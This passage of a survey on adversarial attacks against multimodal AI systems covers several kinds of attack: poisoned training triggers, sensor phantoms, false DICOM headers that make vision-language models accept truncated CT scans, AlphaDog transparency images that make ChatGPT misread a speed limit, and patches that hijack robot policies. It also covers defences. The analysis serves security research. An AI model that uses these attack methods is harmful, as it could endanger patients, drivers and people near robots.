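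Redundant bands didn't protect against an attacker who tampers with training data, either. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained models to label aerial images from colour, near-infrared or both. The two inputs overlap so much that a model using near-infrared alone was nearly as accurate as one using colour. They then put a black line in 10% of the training images and relabelled the foliage there as buildings. At test time, the line made the colour model label 92.4% of foliage pixels as buildings, compared with 93.2% and 93.7% for the two models that used both inputs. Poisoning requires access to training data, which altering a test image does not, but here too a second channel doesn't help if the model learns to respond to the same trigger in both.

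### Finding the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that a standard fusion model can fail when an attacker changes only one of its three inputs. An attacker may therefore not need to falsify separate sensors together, which ought to be harder than falsifying bands in one file. One task was to name the action in a kitchen video from the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. Another was to detect cars from a colour image, a lidar depth map and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. The attacks used ten steps of PGD with a small budget.

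Averaging the outputs of three separate models didn't help. In an average, unlike a majority vote, one large score can outweigh the other two. Suppose the picture and motion models score "wash plate" above "cut onion" by 5 and 4 points. If an attacker changes the sound so that its model scores "cut onion" higher by 30 points, the average also puts "cut onion" first, even though the other two models were right.

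Yang and colleagues' defence tries to identify the false input and leave it out:

1. A separate network turns each input into a list of features.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the three lists and outputs four probabilities, one for each input being false and one for none being false.
3. Four small fusion networks combine the features. Three of them each omit a different input, and one uses all three.
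4. The model adds up the four results, weighted by the four probabilities.

If the odd-one-out network assigns a 90% probability to the sound being false, the defence gives 90% of the weight to the fusion network that never receives the sound. The other 10% goes to networks that do receive it, so the defence reduces the false input's influence but doesn't remove it.

To train the system, Yang and colleagues attack each input in turn, using PGD against the whole model, including the defence. They then train the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked input and the fusion networks to predict correctly. They keep the feature extractors fixed, which reduces the compute needed for training and preserves accuracy on clean data.

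| Task and attacked input | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out | Model built without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: none | 30.2% | 31.4% | – |
| Actions: picture | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Actions: motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Actions: sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars: none | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| Cars: colour image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars: lidar depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars: camera depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

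The scores for cars are average precision. The last column shows what a model could achieve if it were given the attacked input's identity in advance and ignored that input, and the defence comes fairly close. The defence works better for cars, where the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% to 88.6% for actions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the three driving inputs capture much the same scene, whereas a kitchen's sound and motion may have little in common.

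These are strong results for an empirical defence, since the attacker knew how it worked. But the odd-one-out network has no output for two false inputs. If two inputs show the same false scene, the network could discard the correct one.

A single attack can falsify two inputs if they come from the same source. The second depth map comes from cameras, and the motion input comes from the same video as the picture. Yang and colleagues altered each input separately, as someone with access to the data could. A person who puts a misleading object in front of the cameras could change both the colour image and the camera depth map, leaving lidar as the only input that doesn't match. Counting input channels can therefore overstate how many independent sources of information a system has. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs, and attacks in the physical world, to future work.

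### Unequal sensors

An attack on just one sensor can do great harm if the model depends on that sensor far more than on the others. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published models that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. The camera attacks were several kinds of blur and a lens that distorts the picture. The radar attacks shifted the measured distances, removed points or added false ones.

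Camera attacks did much more damage than radar attacks. Under the strongest vertical motion blur, the detector CRN lost 25% of its average precision, and the average error of one distance model rose to about five times its normal level. The worst radar attack, which introduced distance errors of 200%, reduced CRN's average precision by 8% and raised the distance model's error by 13%. Zhou and colleagues say this is because these models take most of their information from the camera. Many of them first identify possible objects in the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match.

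Resistance to radar attacks may be a bad sign, because a model whose output barely changes when its radar data is falsified probably can't use accurate radar data when the camera fails.

The figures don't show how much damage a determined attacker could do, because the attacks followed fixed procedures and were not optimised against the models. Adding 10% more radar points, all of them false, slightly raised both detectors' precision. Object detection scores also stopped falling at about the same level under several camera attacks. A likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera, so the vehicle's other cameras still supplied clean images. Their threat model explicitly excludes simultaneous attacks on the camera and radar.

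### A phantom that two sensors agree on

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulates such an attack on a camera and lidar, without building the equipment. The attacker would shine an infrared laser pattern at a surface so that the camera records a pedestrian or car, and inject false signals into the lidar so that it records matching points at the same place. To simulate this, Khan and Hasan pasted a picture of an object into the camera image in 400 driving scenes and added a cluster of lidar points at the corresponding position, 20 to 40 metres ahead.

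The detector reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%): 176 of the 200 phantom cars and 166 of the 200 phantom pedestrians. Each of these detections had the correct class, a confidence above 0.5 and a box overlapping the intended position.

The detector may never have used the camera, so this result doesn't show that the attack defeated sensor fusion. The detector was based on PointPillars, which in its original form reads only lidar points. Khan and Hasan call their version an early-fusion pipeline and describe, in theory, how such a system attaches image features to each lidar point, but they don't explain how the detector they tested received any. A survey from the same group, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, lists PointPillars among the algorithms that process lidar without camera or radar data.

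Khan and Hasan also report no single-sensor controls. A convincing experiment would test the same scenes with only the pasted picture, with only the lidar points and with both. If both together produced 342 detections and the points alone produced about 340, the picture would have added almost nothing. If the points alone produced 100, the agreement between the sensors would matter.

The phantoms came from a library of objects taken from real scenes, so a good lidar detector should detect them. The 85.5% may largely measure how often PointPillars detects a car or pedestrian in its data. The experiment therefore illustrates what false lidar data can do, but does not show how a real fusion system would respond to coordinated false data.

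### Certifying small changes to every input

A defence can cover attacks on all inputs at once if it assumes a limit on how much of each input the attacker can change. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee against attackers who replace a limited number of elements in every input, such as video and audio frames, with any values.

The defence keeps a small random selection of elements from each input, discards the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. If the attacker changed only a few elements, most selections contain none of them, so the attack doesn't affect the labels those selections produce.

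Let q be the share of selections that contain no changed element. When input i has n_i elements, of which the attacker changes r_i and the defence keeps k_i, the chance that a selection from that input is clean is C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Multiplying these chances over all inputs gives q. The attacker can affect only the remaining share, 1 − q. At worst, all of those selections switch from the leading label to the runner-up, which lowers one share by 1 − q and raises the other by the same amount. Leaving aside small rounding terms, the answer can't change if

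leading share − runner-up share ≥ 2(1 − q)

In a test on emotion recognition, each MMCert selection kept 5 of a clip's 108 video frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight video frames and eight audio frames, about 68% of the video selections and 90% of the audio selections contain no changed frames. The probability that both are clean, q, is therefore about 0.61, so the top label must lead by 78 percentage points. MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of clips against this attack. An earlier method, which draws from a single pool of video and audio frames, certified none.

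At ten changed frames in each input, MMCert's certified accuracy was also zero, probably in part because Wang and colleagues used only 100 selections per clip. Under the formula, the required lead rises to about 93 points, but even if all 100 selections agreed, the confidence calculation could establish a leading share of only about 91%. More selections would allow a tighter estimate, so the zero isn't a hard limit of the method.

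MMCert relies on clean elements within every channel, much as patch defences rely on the clean part of a picture, so it doesn't need a whole channel to be clean. This limits its coverage to attacks that leave enough elements unchanged. Eight video frames are 7% of the clip, but eight audio frames are only 0.01% of the sound. The certificate would not apply to quiet noise throughout the recording, because the noise would change every audio frame.

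### What comparing channels can't reveal

The odd-one-out network and the wetness index both look for disagreement between channels. No check of this kind can detect a false scene on which every channel agrees. The argument has three premises:

1. The check's result depends only on the channels' readings.
2. The attacker can make every channel give the readings that a different, genuine scene would produce.
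3. The check accepts those readings when the scene is genuine.

The check therefore also accepts the attacker's readings. Suppose the road is empty, but the camera and lidar both supply exactly the data a real pedestrian would produce. The check receives the same input as it would for a real pedestrian, so it must give the same result. If it raises a false alarm for 2% of real pedestrians, it will also raise an alarm for 2% of perfect phantoms. Better training can't change this, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

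A designer can avoid the conclusion only by making one of the premises false. For example, the check could use a map or earlier readings as well as current ones, since a pedestrian who appears in the middle of the road without having walked there is suspicious. For a robot, the designer might use joint readings as the trusted channel. Any such reference helps only if the attacker can't alter it too. A medical scan's header, for instance, travels in the same file as the image, so an attacker who can change the image may also be able to change the header.

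The designer could instead make the check stricter, but it would then reject some genuine scenes, and a vehicle that often brakes for false alarms or ignores pedestrians is of little use. In practice, defenders rely mostly on attackers being unable to make every channel match.

Consistency checks between sensors can often help against an attacker who can change only some of them. For example, an attacker who can change the camera but not the lidar has to avoid any contradiction that the check would detect, which rules out many attacks. The argument against these checks applies only when the attacker can make all the sensors agree.

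### How costly is coordination?

One objection is that full agreement is too difficult to achieve in the physical world. Khan and Hasan's attacker needs a clear view of the vehicle, two kinds of equipment and a good estimate of how the camera and lidar are aligned. The false signals must arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other while the vehicle moves. Khan and colleagues add that car cameras filter out much infrared light, that a strong laser can saturate the sensor instead of drawing a clear pattern, and that false lidar pulses need precise timing. They do not claim that the whole attack would work on a real road. Du and colleagues' paint results also support the objection, since their attacker almost failed when it had to affect 13 bands with real materials.

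These difficulties justify counting redundancy as a partial defence against physical attackers, but not every attacker faces them. An attacker who can write to the file or memory where a system stores its readings can change every channel with the same program. A physical attacker can also sometimes affect several sensors without synchronised equipment. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work on single objects designed to mislead a camera and lidar together, and in one case radar as well. The false readings stay aligned because they come from the same object, although the attacker still has to find a shape and surface that mislead every sensor.

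The small number of published attacks on sensor fusion is weak evidence that it is safe. Of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey, only seven attacked sensor fusion, and some of those altered the input to only one sensor. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the cost of equipment and researchers' limited access to commercial vehicles, obstacles that a well-funded attacker may not face.

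### Pairs of images from different dates

Some systems receive two inputs that are expected to differ. To map changes in land use, a model compares satellite images of the same place from two dates and reports where the land changed, what it was before and what it became. A difference between the images may be a new building, so the system can't treat every difference as a sign of attack. An attacker can edit the later image to hide the building, so that the two images match and the change doesn't appear on the map.

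*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) tests six models on four datasets. It specifies that the attacker can change the earlier image, the later image or both, with a separate ℓ∞ budget for each. Because the budgets are separate, an attacker who can change both images can make every change available to an attacker who can change only one.

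They found that altering one image can also corrupt the model's output for the other date. One way this happens is through the final maps. The model predicts the type of land at each date and, separately, where the land changed. In Yu and colleagues' evaluation, the final map for each date keeps the predicted land type only where the model also predicts a change, and marks everything else as unchanged. Because the prediction of change depends on both images, an attacker can alter the final map for the earlier date by editing only the later image.

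The final maps could also be badly wrong while the simpler map of where change occurred stayed fairly accurate. For example, if a forest became a building site, the model might mark the right area as changed but report that farmland became water. An evaluator who checked only the location of changes would miss this error. However, the attacks transferred poorly between models, so an attacker without the target model's weights would have more difficulty, even with access to both images.

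## Metadata and file structure

Camera, lidar and spectral data record the scene, but a system may also receive metadata, such as a date, a scan's header or instructions for displaying a picture. Metadata can affect a model by three routes.

| Route | Example | What a pixel defence receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fields the model reads | A header that describes a damaged scan as complete | The true image, unaltered |
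| File settings for decoding or display | A transparency layer, or an instruction to rotate the picture | An ordinary image, but not the one a person sees |
| Traces in the pixels | Faint marks of a camera model or of JPEG compression | The traces themselves, across the whole picture |

Pixel defences such as masking and blurring cannot counter a false metadata field, because the image itself is clean. Nor can they counter changes to file settings, which take effect before the defence runs and leave no perturbation to remove. They can act only on traces left in the pixels, and must process the whole image to do so.

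### A CT scan and its header

A vision-language model takes images and text and replies in text. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, tested how such models check CT scans when the header contradicts the picture. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body, and the headers follow DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The check matters because doctors compare scans to see whether a lung nodule is growing, and a scan that lost slices in transfer would distort the comparison.

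Each case was a pair of image series from one study. The models had to accept the pair if both series covered the same length of the body with no slices missing, and reject it otherwise. Avelar took 60 intact pairs from a US lung-screening trial and made three defective versions of each, by cutting slices from one end of a series, from its middle, or from opposite ends of the two series, for a total of 240 cases. The correct answers came from the recorded slice positions. The models received one front-on plane through each series, in two views. The aligned view showed missing parts in black. The native view stacked the remaining slices and labelled their positions, which made the defects harder to spot.

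Of the nine models, only Nemotron-3.5-VL, Gemma 4, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could tell defective pairs from sound ones well enough for the main comparison. Avelar then gave these four a one-line header summary that falsely described a defective pair as complete. The summary came either in the same prompt as the image or in a second message, after the model had answered from the image alone. The table gives the share of defective pairs that each model admitted when it had the false summary, counting only pairs it had correctly refused from the image.

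| Model and view | Header with image | Header after answer | After answer, with warning | After answer, as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, aligned | 43% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Nemotron, native | 97% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Haiku, aligned | 2% | 91% | 1% | 52% |
| Haiku, native | 35% | 99% | 9% | 96% |
| Sonnet, aligned | 0% | 21% | 0% | 71% |
| Sonnet, native | 1% | 74% | 0% | 97% |

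Gemma's figures in the aligned view rose from 11% to 64%, but on only 15 patients.

The effect also worked in the other direction. When the models had correctly admitted a sound pair and then received a header that falsely reported a truncation, they reversed their answer every time: 92 out of 92 for Nemotron, 64 out of 64 for Haiku and 99 out of 99 for Sonnet. When they received a true header, they corrected 87 of their 88 wrong refusals of sound pairs. When Avelar gave the two Claude models the false header first and the image second, the models corrected between 98% and 100% of the errors the header had caused.

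The models therefore tended to follow whichever source came last, but recency alone doesn't explain all the results. When a false "truncated" header arrived together with the image, all three models refused every sound pair in both views. When both sources were in a single prompt, the models usually refused if either source indicated a problem.

Several controls help rule out other explanations. A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals and only two of 253 correct admissions, so the models weren't changing their decisions just because they were asked again. Claiming that the pair was complete, without giving any header values, reversed at most 5% of the Claude models' detections but 30% to 44% of Nemotron's. Haiku wrongly refused 55% of sound pairs in the aligned view, so some of its detections may reflect a habit of refusing. But the pattern was the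 same when Avelar counted only defects whose sound version the model had admitted. It also appeared in 24 unedited pairs with real mismatches. Haiku refused 23 of these from the image in the aligned view. It admitted five when the false header came with the image and 21 when it came afterwards.

The warning in the table was a note to the model that the header might be wrong and that it should trust the image. It cut reversals on defective pairs to 9% or less. However, Haiku still followed a false "truncated" header on 95% to 96% of sound pairs. The warning also raised Nemotron's refusals of sound pairs with correct headers from 0% to 12% when the header and image came together.

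Avelar presents this as a reliability fault, not an attack. A header can become false by accident, for example if software writes it from the planned scan and some slices are then lost. But an attacker who can write to the header could produce the same result without gradients or any knowledge of the model. The rates are not a worst case, because Avelar didn't search for the header most likely to mislead the model.

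Some attackers can probably gain that access. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) studies DICOM servers that anyone can reach over the internet. It assumes that if a harmless scanning program can connect to a server and issue commands, an attacker can too, and could then insert false records or replace real ones. A designer therefore needs a reason to treat the header as a trusted channel.

### AlphaDog: one file, two pictures

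Some image formats, including PNG, store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This alpha value sets the pixel's opacity, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). A web browser or image viewer blends the pixel with the background:

displayed = alpha × stored + (1 − alpha) × background

Image viewers use a pixel's alpha value, or opacity, to blend it with the background, but many vision models discard alpha and use only the stored colours. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) uses this difference to make a file that people see as one picture and a model receives as another. Suppose a pixel has a stored brightness of 0.2 and the attacker wants people to see 0.6 on a white page. The attacker sets alpha to 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the model still receives 0.2. By repeating the calculation at every pixel, the attacker can make people see a cat when the stored colours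 show the model a dog.

On a white background, the required alpha is (1 − displayed)/(1 − stored). Alpha can't exceed 1, so the stored picture must be at least as dark as the displayed one at every pixel. One alpha value also can't set three colours independently, so the attack works only on grey images or grey parts of colour images, such as X-rays, CT scans and the black-and-white parts of road signs.

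Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images and tested 100 systems, 80 of them open-source models and 20 commercial cloud services. Of these systems, 98 discarded the alpha (transparency) channel and two blended the image with a plain background. Every attack, including those tailored to systems that blend, succeeded if the system accepted the file format, and all the systems accepted PNG. In one example, ChatGPT read a speed limit as 75 when people saw 20. Each image took about 13 milliseconds to make on a laptop and required no queries to the target.

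Twenty participants also viewed attack images designed for a white background. All of them named the picture Xia and Chen intended people to see, and none noticed anything odd. Some image viewers use a grey background, which can reveal the hidden picture. Xia and Chen reduce this risk by keeping the hidden picture very dark, with a brightness of at most 0.2. On grey backgrounds they report a mean squared error below 0.08. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.28 per pixel, which people might well notice.

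The 100% success rate is due to a fault in the code that loads the file. The models recognise the picture they receive, so they aren't fragile in the usual sense. Most of the open-source models either used a library function that drops the alpha channel by default or had code that removed it.

A pixel budget can't describe the gap between the cat that a file displays and the dog that the model receives. If an evaluator treats the cat as the original and the dog as the altered input, the change is as large as the difference between any two photographs, far beyond a budget of 8/255, although nobody looking at the file would notice it. If the evaluator starts from the pixels that the model receives, the change is zero. Either way, a classifier perfectly robust to small pixel changes would still answer "dog".

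McKee and Noever described the same weakness a year earlier in *Transparency Attacks* (2024), but found the alpha values by gradient descent instead of a formula. Their images also worked only in grey, and the hidden picture could also show through when a viewer used a dark theme instead of a light one, or the reverse.

Metadata can also mislead people when there is no attacker. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a photograph that a phone had stored sideways, with a tag specifying the rotation needed to display it upright. The researchers' program did not apply the tag and produced a sideways test image, while another program applied it when loading the original for comparison. Google's Gemini sometimes turned the test image upright. The researchers first took this for a discovery about how the model generates images, and later retracted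 two experiments.

Xia and Chen also built a detector. It compares the brightness values of the stored picture with those of the picture blended onto each of 256 grey backgrounds, and raises an alarm if any comparison shows less than 5% overlap. It correctly sorted 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images. They argue that an attacker can't evade it, because more overlap would make the hidden picture visible. Their argument applies to attacks on a whole image. If the attacker changes only a small grey road sign in a colour street scene, the rest of the picture will overlap almost perfectly. A comparison over the whole image would probably miss the attack, so the defender would need to check each region separately.

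### Camera and processing traces

A camera's effects on a picture remain after the metadata fields that name the camera are deleted. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image encoders, including versions of CLIP. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from an encoder's embedding alone, how a picture had been taken or processed. With the best encoders, it identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Even when they covered 95% of each picture to hide its subject, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-like encoder, compared with 11% by chance.

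The traces a camera leaves in a photograph can affect a model's answers. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the photograph of the same subject taken with the other type of camera. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the wrong candidates also came from the other type. When the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, one of these encoders scored below 85%.

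One explanation, from *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), is that the subject of a picture in training data correlates with how the picture was taken and processed. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A model can therefore learn to use the traces of capture and processing as an easy clue to the subject.

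To test whether a network learns to encode JPEG compression when it is linked to image class, researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned a setting to each class and varied the share of images that used their class's setting, with random settings for the rest. When all the settings were random, the trained network's features contained almost no information about compression. As the link grew stronger, the features contained more, and compression interfered more with recognition. With a strong link, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed by the same class-by-class rule, so the network was using compression as a clue. Its features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which the experiment had not linked to the classes.

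They found a similar pattern with real camera settings. From a large collection of captioned web images, they drew three sets of 6.4 million. The association between subject and camera settings in these sets was 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Camera type interfered most with the networks trained on the set with the strongest association.

An attacker might exploit this by recompressing a picture with the settings typical of another class. Ramos and colleagues warn of malicious use, but neither study built such an attack, and the effect on an ordinary classifier may be small. Stojnić and colleagues compared two extreme cases, one in which only reference images of the correct class shared the test image's processing and one in which only those of wrong classes did. For a network trained on generated pictures, accuracy differed by 2 percentage points for JPEG compression and 6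 for resizing. They describe these figures as comparable to those for ordinary ImageNet training.

Since the traces are in the pixels, training can reduce a model's dependence on them. A combination of blurring, random colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. It also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. For existing models, Stojnić and colleagues added a single layer trained to hide the JPEG settings, which reduced sensitivity to other traces too. But these traces help to identify AI-generated images, and the networks that relied on them most detected such images better. A guarantee against small pixel changes would cover recompression only if recompression changed every pixel by less than the budget.

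### Budgets for dates, categories and headers

A norm works reasonably well for pixels because they all measure the same kind of thing, but it can give absurd results for metadata. For example, if a model receives the day of the year as a number, 31 December is 365 and 1 January is 1, so a change of one day has a size of 364.

An ℓ∞ budget works even less well for categories. A model usually receives a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so "forest" might be (1, 0, 0) and "crops" (0, 1, 0). Switching categories always has an ℓ∞ size of 1. A budget of 0.1 therefore rules out every real change but permits (0.9, 0.1, 0), which no valid record contains. A budget of 1 permits every switch, but also countless meaningless values.

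Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue for measuring a change by what it costs the attacker. Their example is a fraud detector that reads the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, but it is unclear what it would mean for the switch to be "imperceptible". They replace the norm with a cost c(x, x′) for turning record x into x′, and require c(x, x′) ≤ ε. The cost can depend on the field and the direction of the change, and can be summed over several fields.

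They also consider what the attacker gains. An attack is worth making only if the gain minus the cost reaches some margin. If faking a device costs $50, a thief might do it to steal $2,000 but not to steal $40. In their experiments, defences that treated every attack as equally important could do worse against attackers who valued some attacks more than others. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs.

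Cost alone can still permit impossible records. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, therefore built a benchmark of more than 200 models for tabular data, meaning records made up of separate fields. It specifies three kinds of rule:

- **Valid values.** A network packet can't exceed 1,500 bytes.
- **Fixed fields.** A loan applicant can't change the fields that the lender controls.
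- **Links between fields.** The hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address.

The benchmark counts an attack as a failure if it breaks a rule. These rules affect which model looks best, because with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. Valid attacks still cut the accuracy of one detector of phishing addresses from 93.6% to 8.9%. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 56.7%. The benchmark limits the size of valid changes with an ℓ2 norm, which Simonetto and colleagues kept because nobody had compared the alternatives with one another or with human judgement.

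Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, showed that unsuitable attacks can badly mislead an evaluator. They tested a network intrusion detector on 1,000 records with four fields, two of them categorical. They used HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, and A2PM, which is suited to tabular data.

| Attack | Valid categories? | Predictions changed | After discounting unrealistic records |
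|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | No | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, categories repaired afterwards | Yes | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | Yes | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The original HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in places where only 0 or 1 makes sense, so its 81.8% figure exaggerates what that attack could do in practice. The figure that discounts invalid attacks understates the detector's weakness, because it leaves out the valid ones that the search missed. It makes the detector look almost invulnerable even though valid attacks can defeat it. On the paper's worst-case robustness scale from 0 to 100, the detector scored 73 with the unsuitable attacks and 13 with the valid ones. The tool doesn't yet check links between fields, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work.

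The same rules can define a budget for a scan's header. The number of slices must be a positive whole number, and it must agree with the slice spacing and the stated length of the scan. If the header lists 300 slices 1 mm apart but a length of 200 mm, at least one of those values is wrong. Someone who can already write to the file can change another field with almost no extra effort, so a limit on effort does little to restrict them. The defender has to rely on the other rules, but a careful attacker will change the length as well as the count so that the two still agree.

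### Remedies and their limits

Discarding a field is the surest way to stop it from misleading a model. But this also removes useful information, since true headers corrected 87 wrong refusals. Some fields are needed to prepare the image. A nodule 12 pixels wide measures 6 mm if each pixel is 0.5 mm across, but a false header that doubles the pixel size makes it measure 12 mm. Discarding the transparency layer makes AlphaDog possible, and discarding camera fields leaves the traces in place.

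A standard decoding step addresses AlphaDog more directly. One program blends any transparency with a fixed background, applies any rotation and saves a plain image, which both people and the model then use. A system that doesn't need transparency can reject files that contain it. The decoding step doesn't protect against the attack if people keep viewing the original file, because an attacker can design an image that looks different on the viewer's background than on the program's. It also can't verify that a setting is correct, so it would apply a false pixel size.

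Digital signatures can reveal later changes to a file. C2PA, an industry standard for provenance, attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the record hasn't changed since, but not that its claims are true. A missing signature proves little, because some social media sites remove metadata from uploads, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes.

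The standard also has gaps. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. An approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning, because the phone stores the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. They could also replace timestamps undetected. Better specifications could close these gaps, and Golaszewski and colleagues recommend protecting the entire file.

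Better specifications would not stop a genuine device from signing false content. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Adam Horshack put an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's file format, then got a camera to sign it using multiple-exposure mode. Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate, but Golaszewski and colleagues found an approved tool that still accepted the signature. In medical imaging, if a scanner signs each slice separately, a truncated scan will still pass because every remaining slice has a valid signature.

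Cross-checks compare the metadata with something else, such as the pixels. Avelar wrote a simple program that used only the pixels and rejected any pair of series that differed by more than 3% in extent or brightness pattern. It missed one of 360 artificial defects and none of 48 views of real ones. A false header couldn't change the result because the program didn't use the header. Avelar therefore recommends checking inputs outside the model where possible.

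Cross-checking metadata against the image works for missing slices because they leave visible evidence. A scan gives only a rough idea of a patient's age, and a photograph of bare ground may fit several dates, so a false age or date within the plausible range would pass. Like consistency checks between sensors, cross-checks are also limited because an attacker may control both sides of the comparison. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Mirsky and colleagues edited the images in DICOM files to add or remove signs of lung cancer.

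## Recoverable and systemic failures

In Avelar's scan tests, a false header misled several models, but two of them corrected nearly all their errors once they received the image. An attack that works on many cases and several models can therefore still do damage that is easy to undo.

Researchers have no settled terms for this difference. In work on patches, "certified recovery" means returning the correct label while the patch is still there. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot's situation recoverable if the robot can still finish its task after the patch is gone. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses "recovery" for the share of lost performance that a defence regains. If an attack cuts a score from 90 to 10 and a defence raises it to 50, the recovery is 0.5. Different papers call attacks that work in many settings "universal", "transferable" or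 "systematic".

It helps to ask three separate questions:

- **Recoverable:** can a procedure fixed in advance restore the right output from what the attacker left alone?
- **Systemic:** does the same attack work across many inputs, tasks or models?
- **Persistent:** does the failure continue after the attack stops?

Persistence matters most for robots because a wrong movement changes what the robot's camera records next, whereas a classifier processes each picture separately. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that such errors compound over a long task and can cause irreversible physical harm.

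### One patch for many tasks and models

Much of the evidence concerns vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models trained on images and text. Researchers often test OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, on four suites of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, put an optimised patch on the robot's arm, and OpenVLA failed every trial in all four suites. A patch that imitated a small object in the scene caused failure rates of 64% to 95%. Random noise over the whole picture caused average failure rates of 48% to 85%, depending on the noise type.

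Yan and colleagues used the model's gradients to design the patches but drew the noise at random, so these figures don't show that a small region is more dangerous than a whole image. When they attacked the picture and the instruction together, leaving the model with no clean input, failure rates averaged 96% to 100%. The arm patch alone had already reached 100%, so the test couldn't measure any extra harm from the wider scope.

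A failure is systemic only if the same patch works in settings it wasn't designed for. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial suite, then tested it unchanged on 11 other models: OpenVLA's versions for the other three suites, and four versions each of two other designs, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The patch raised the average failure rate across the 11 models from 13% to 62%.

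| Models tested | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 28.7% | 33.5% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1% | 6.9% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3% | 9.6% | 21.1% |

The patch causes failures that are clearly systemic in OpenVLA and mostly systemic in UniVLA, but much less so in CronusVLA. CronusVLA uses several video frames instead of one, which may protect it, although the results don't isolate the reason.

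Fu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the models' shared need to locate the robot's own arm in the picture in order to plan a movement. Patches that earlier researchers had optimised only to cause wrong movements came to resemble parts of a robot arm. VLA-Hijack deliberately gives the patch the features of an arm and weakens the features by which the model recognises the real one. Even an ordinary picture of an arm raised the Spatial model's failure rate from 16% to 66%. A patch optimised on real-world photographs also worked in simulation, with an average failure rate of 64% across all 12 models.

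### Comparing the camera with the joints

A patch of this kind gives the model a false idea of where the arm is, but the arm's true position stays the same, and sensors in the joints measure it. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, built a defence on this fact. ("Proprioceptive" refers to a robot's measurements of its own body.) The defence lays a grid over the picture and proceeds as follows:

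1. Use the joint readings, the robot's known dimensions and the camera's calibration to calculate where the wrist and gripper should appear. Mark those grid cells.
2. In each cell k, compare the model's visual features with those of the robot and of the background in clean training pictures. Convert the results into weights w_k that add up to 1 and are largest where the features look most like the robot.
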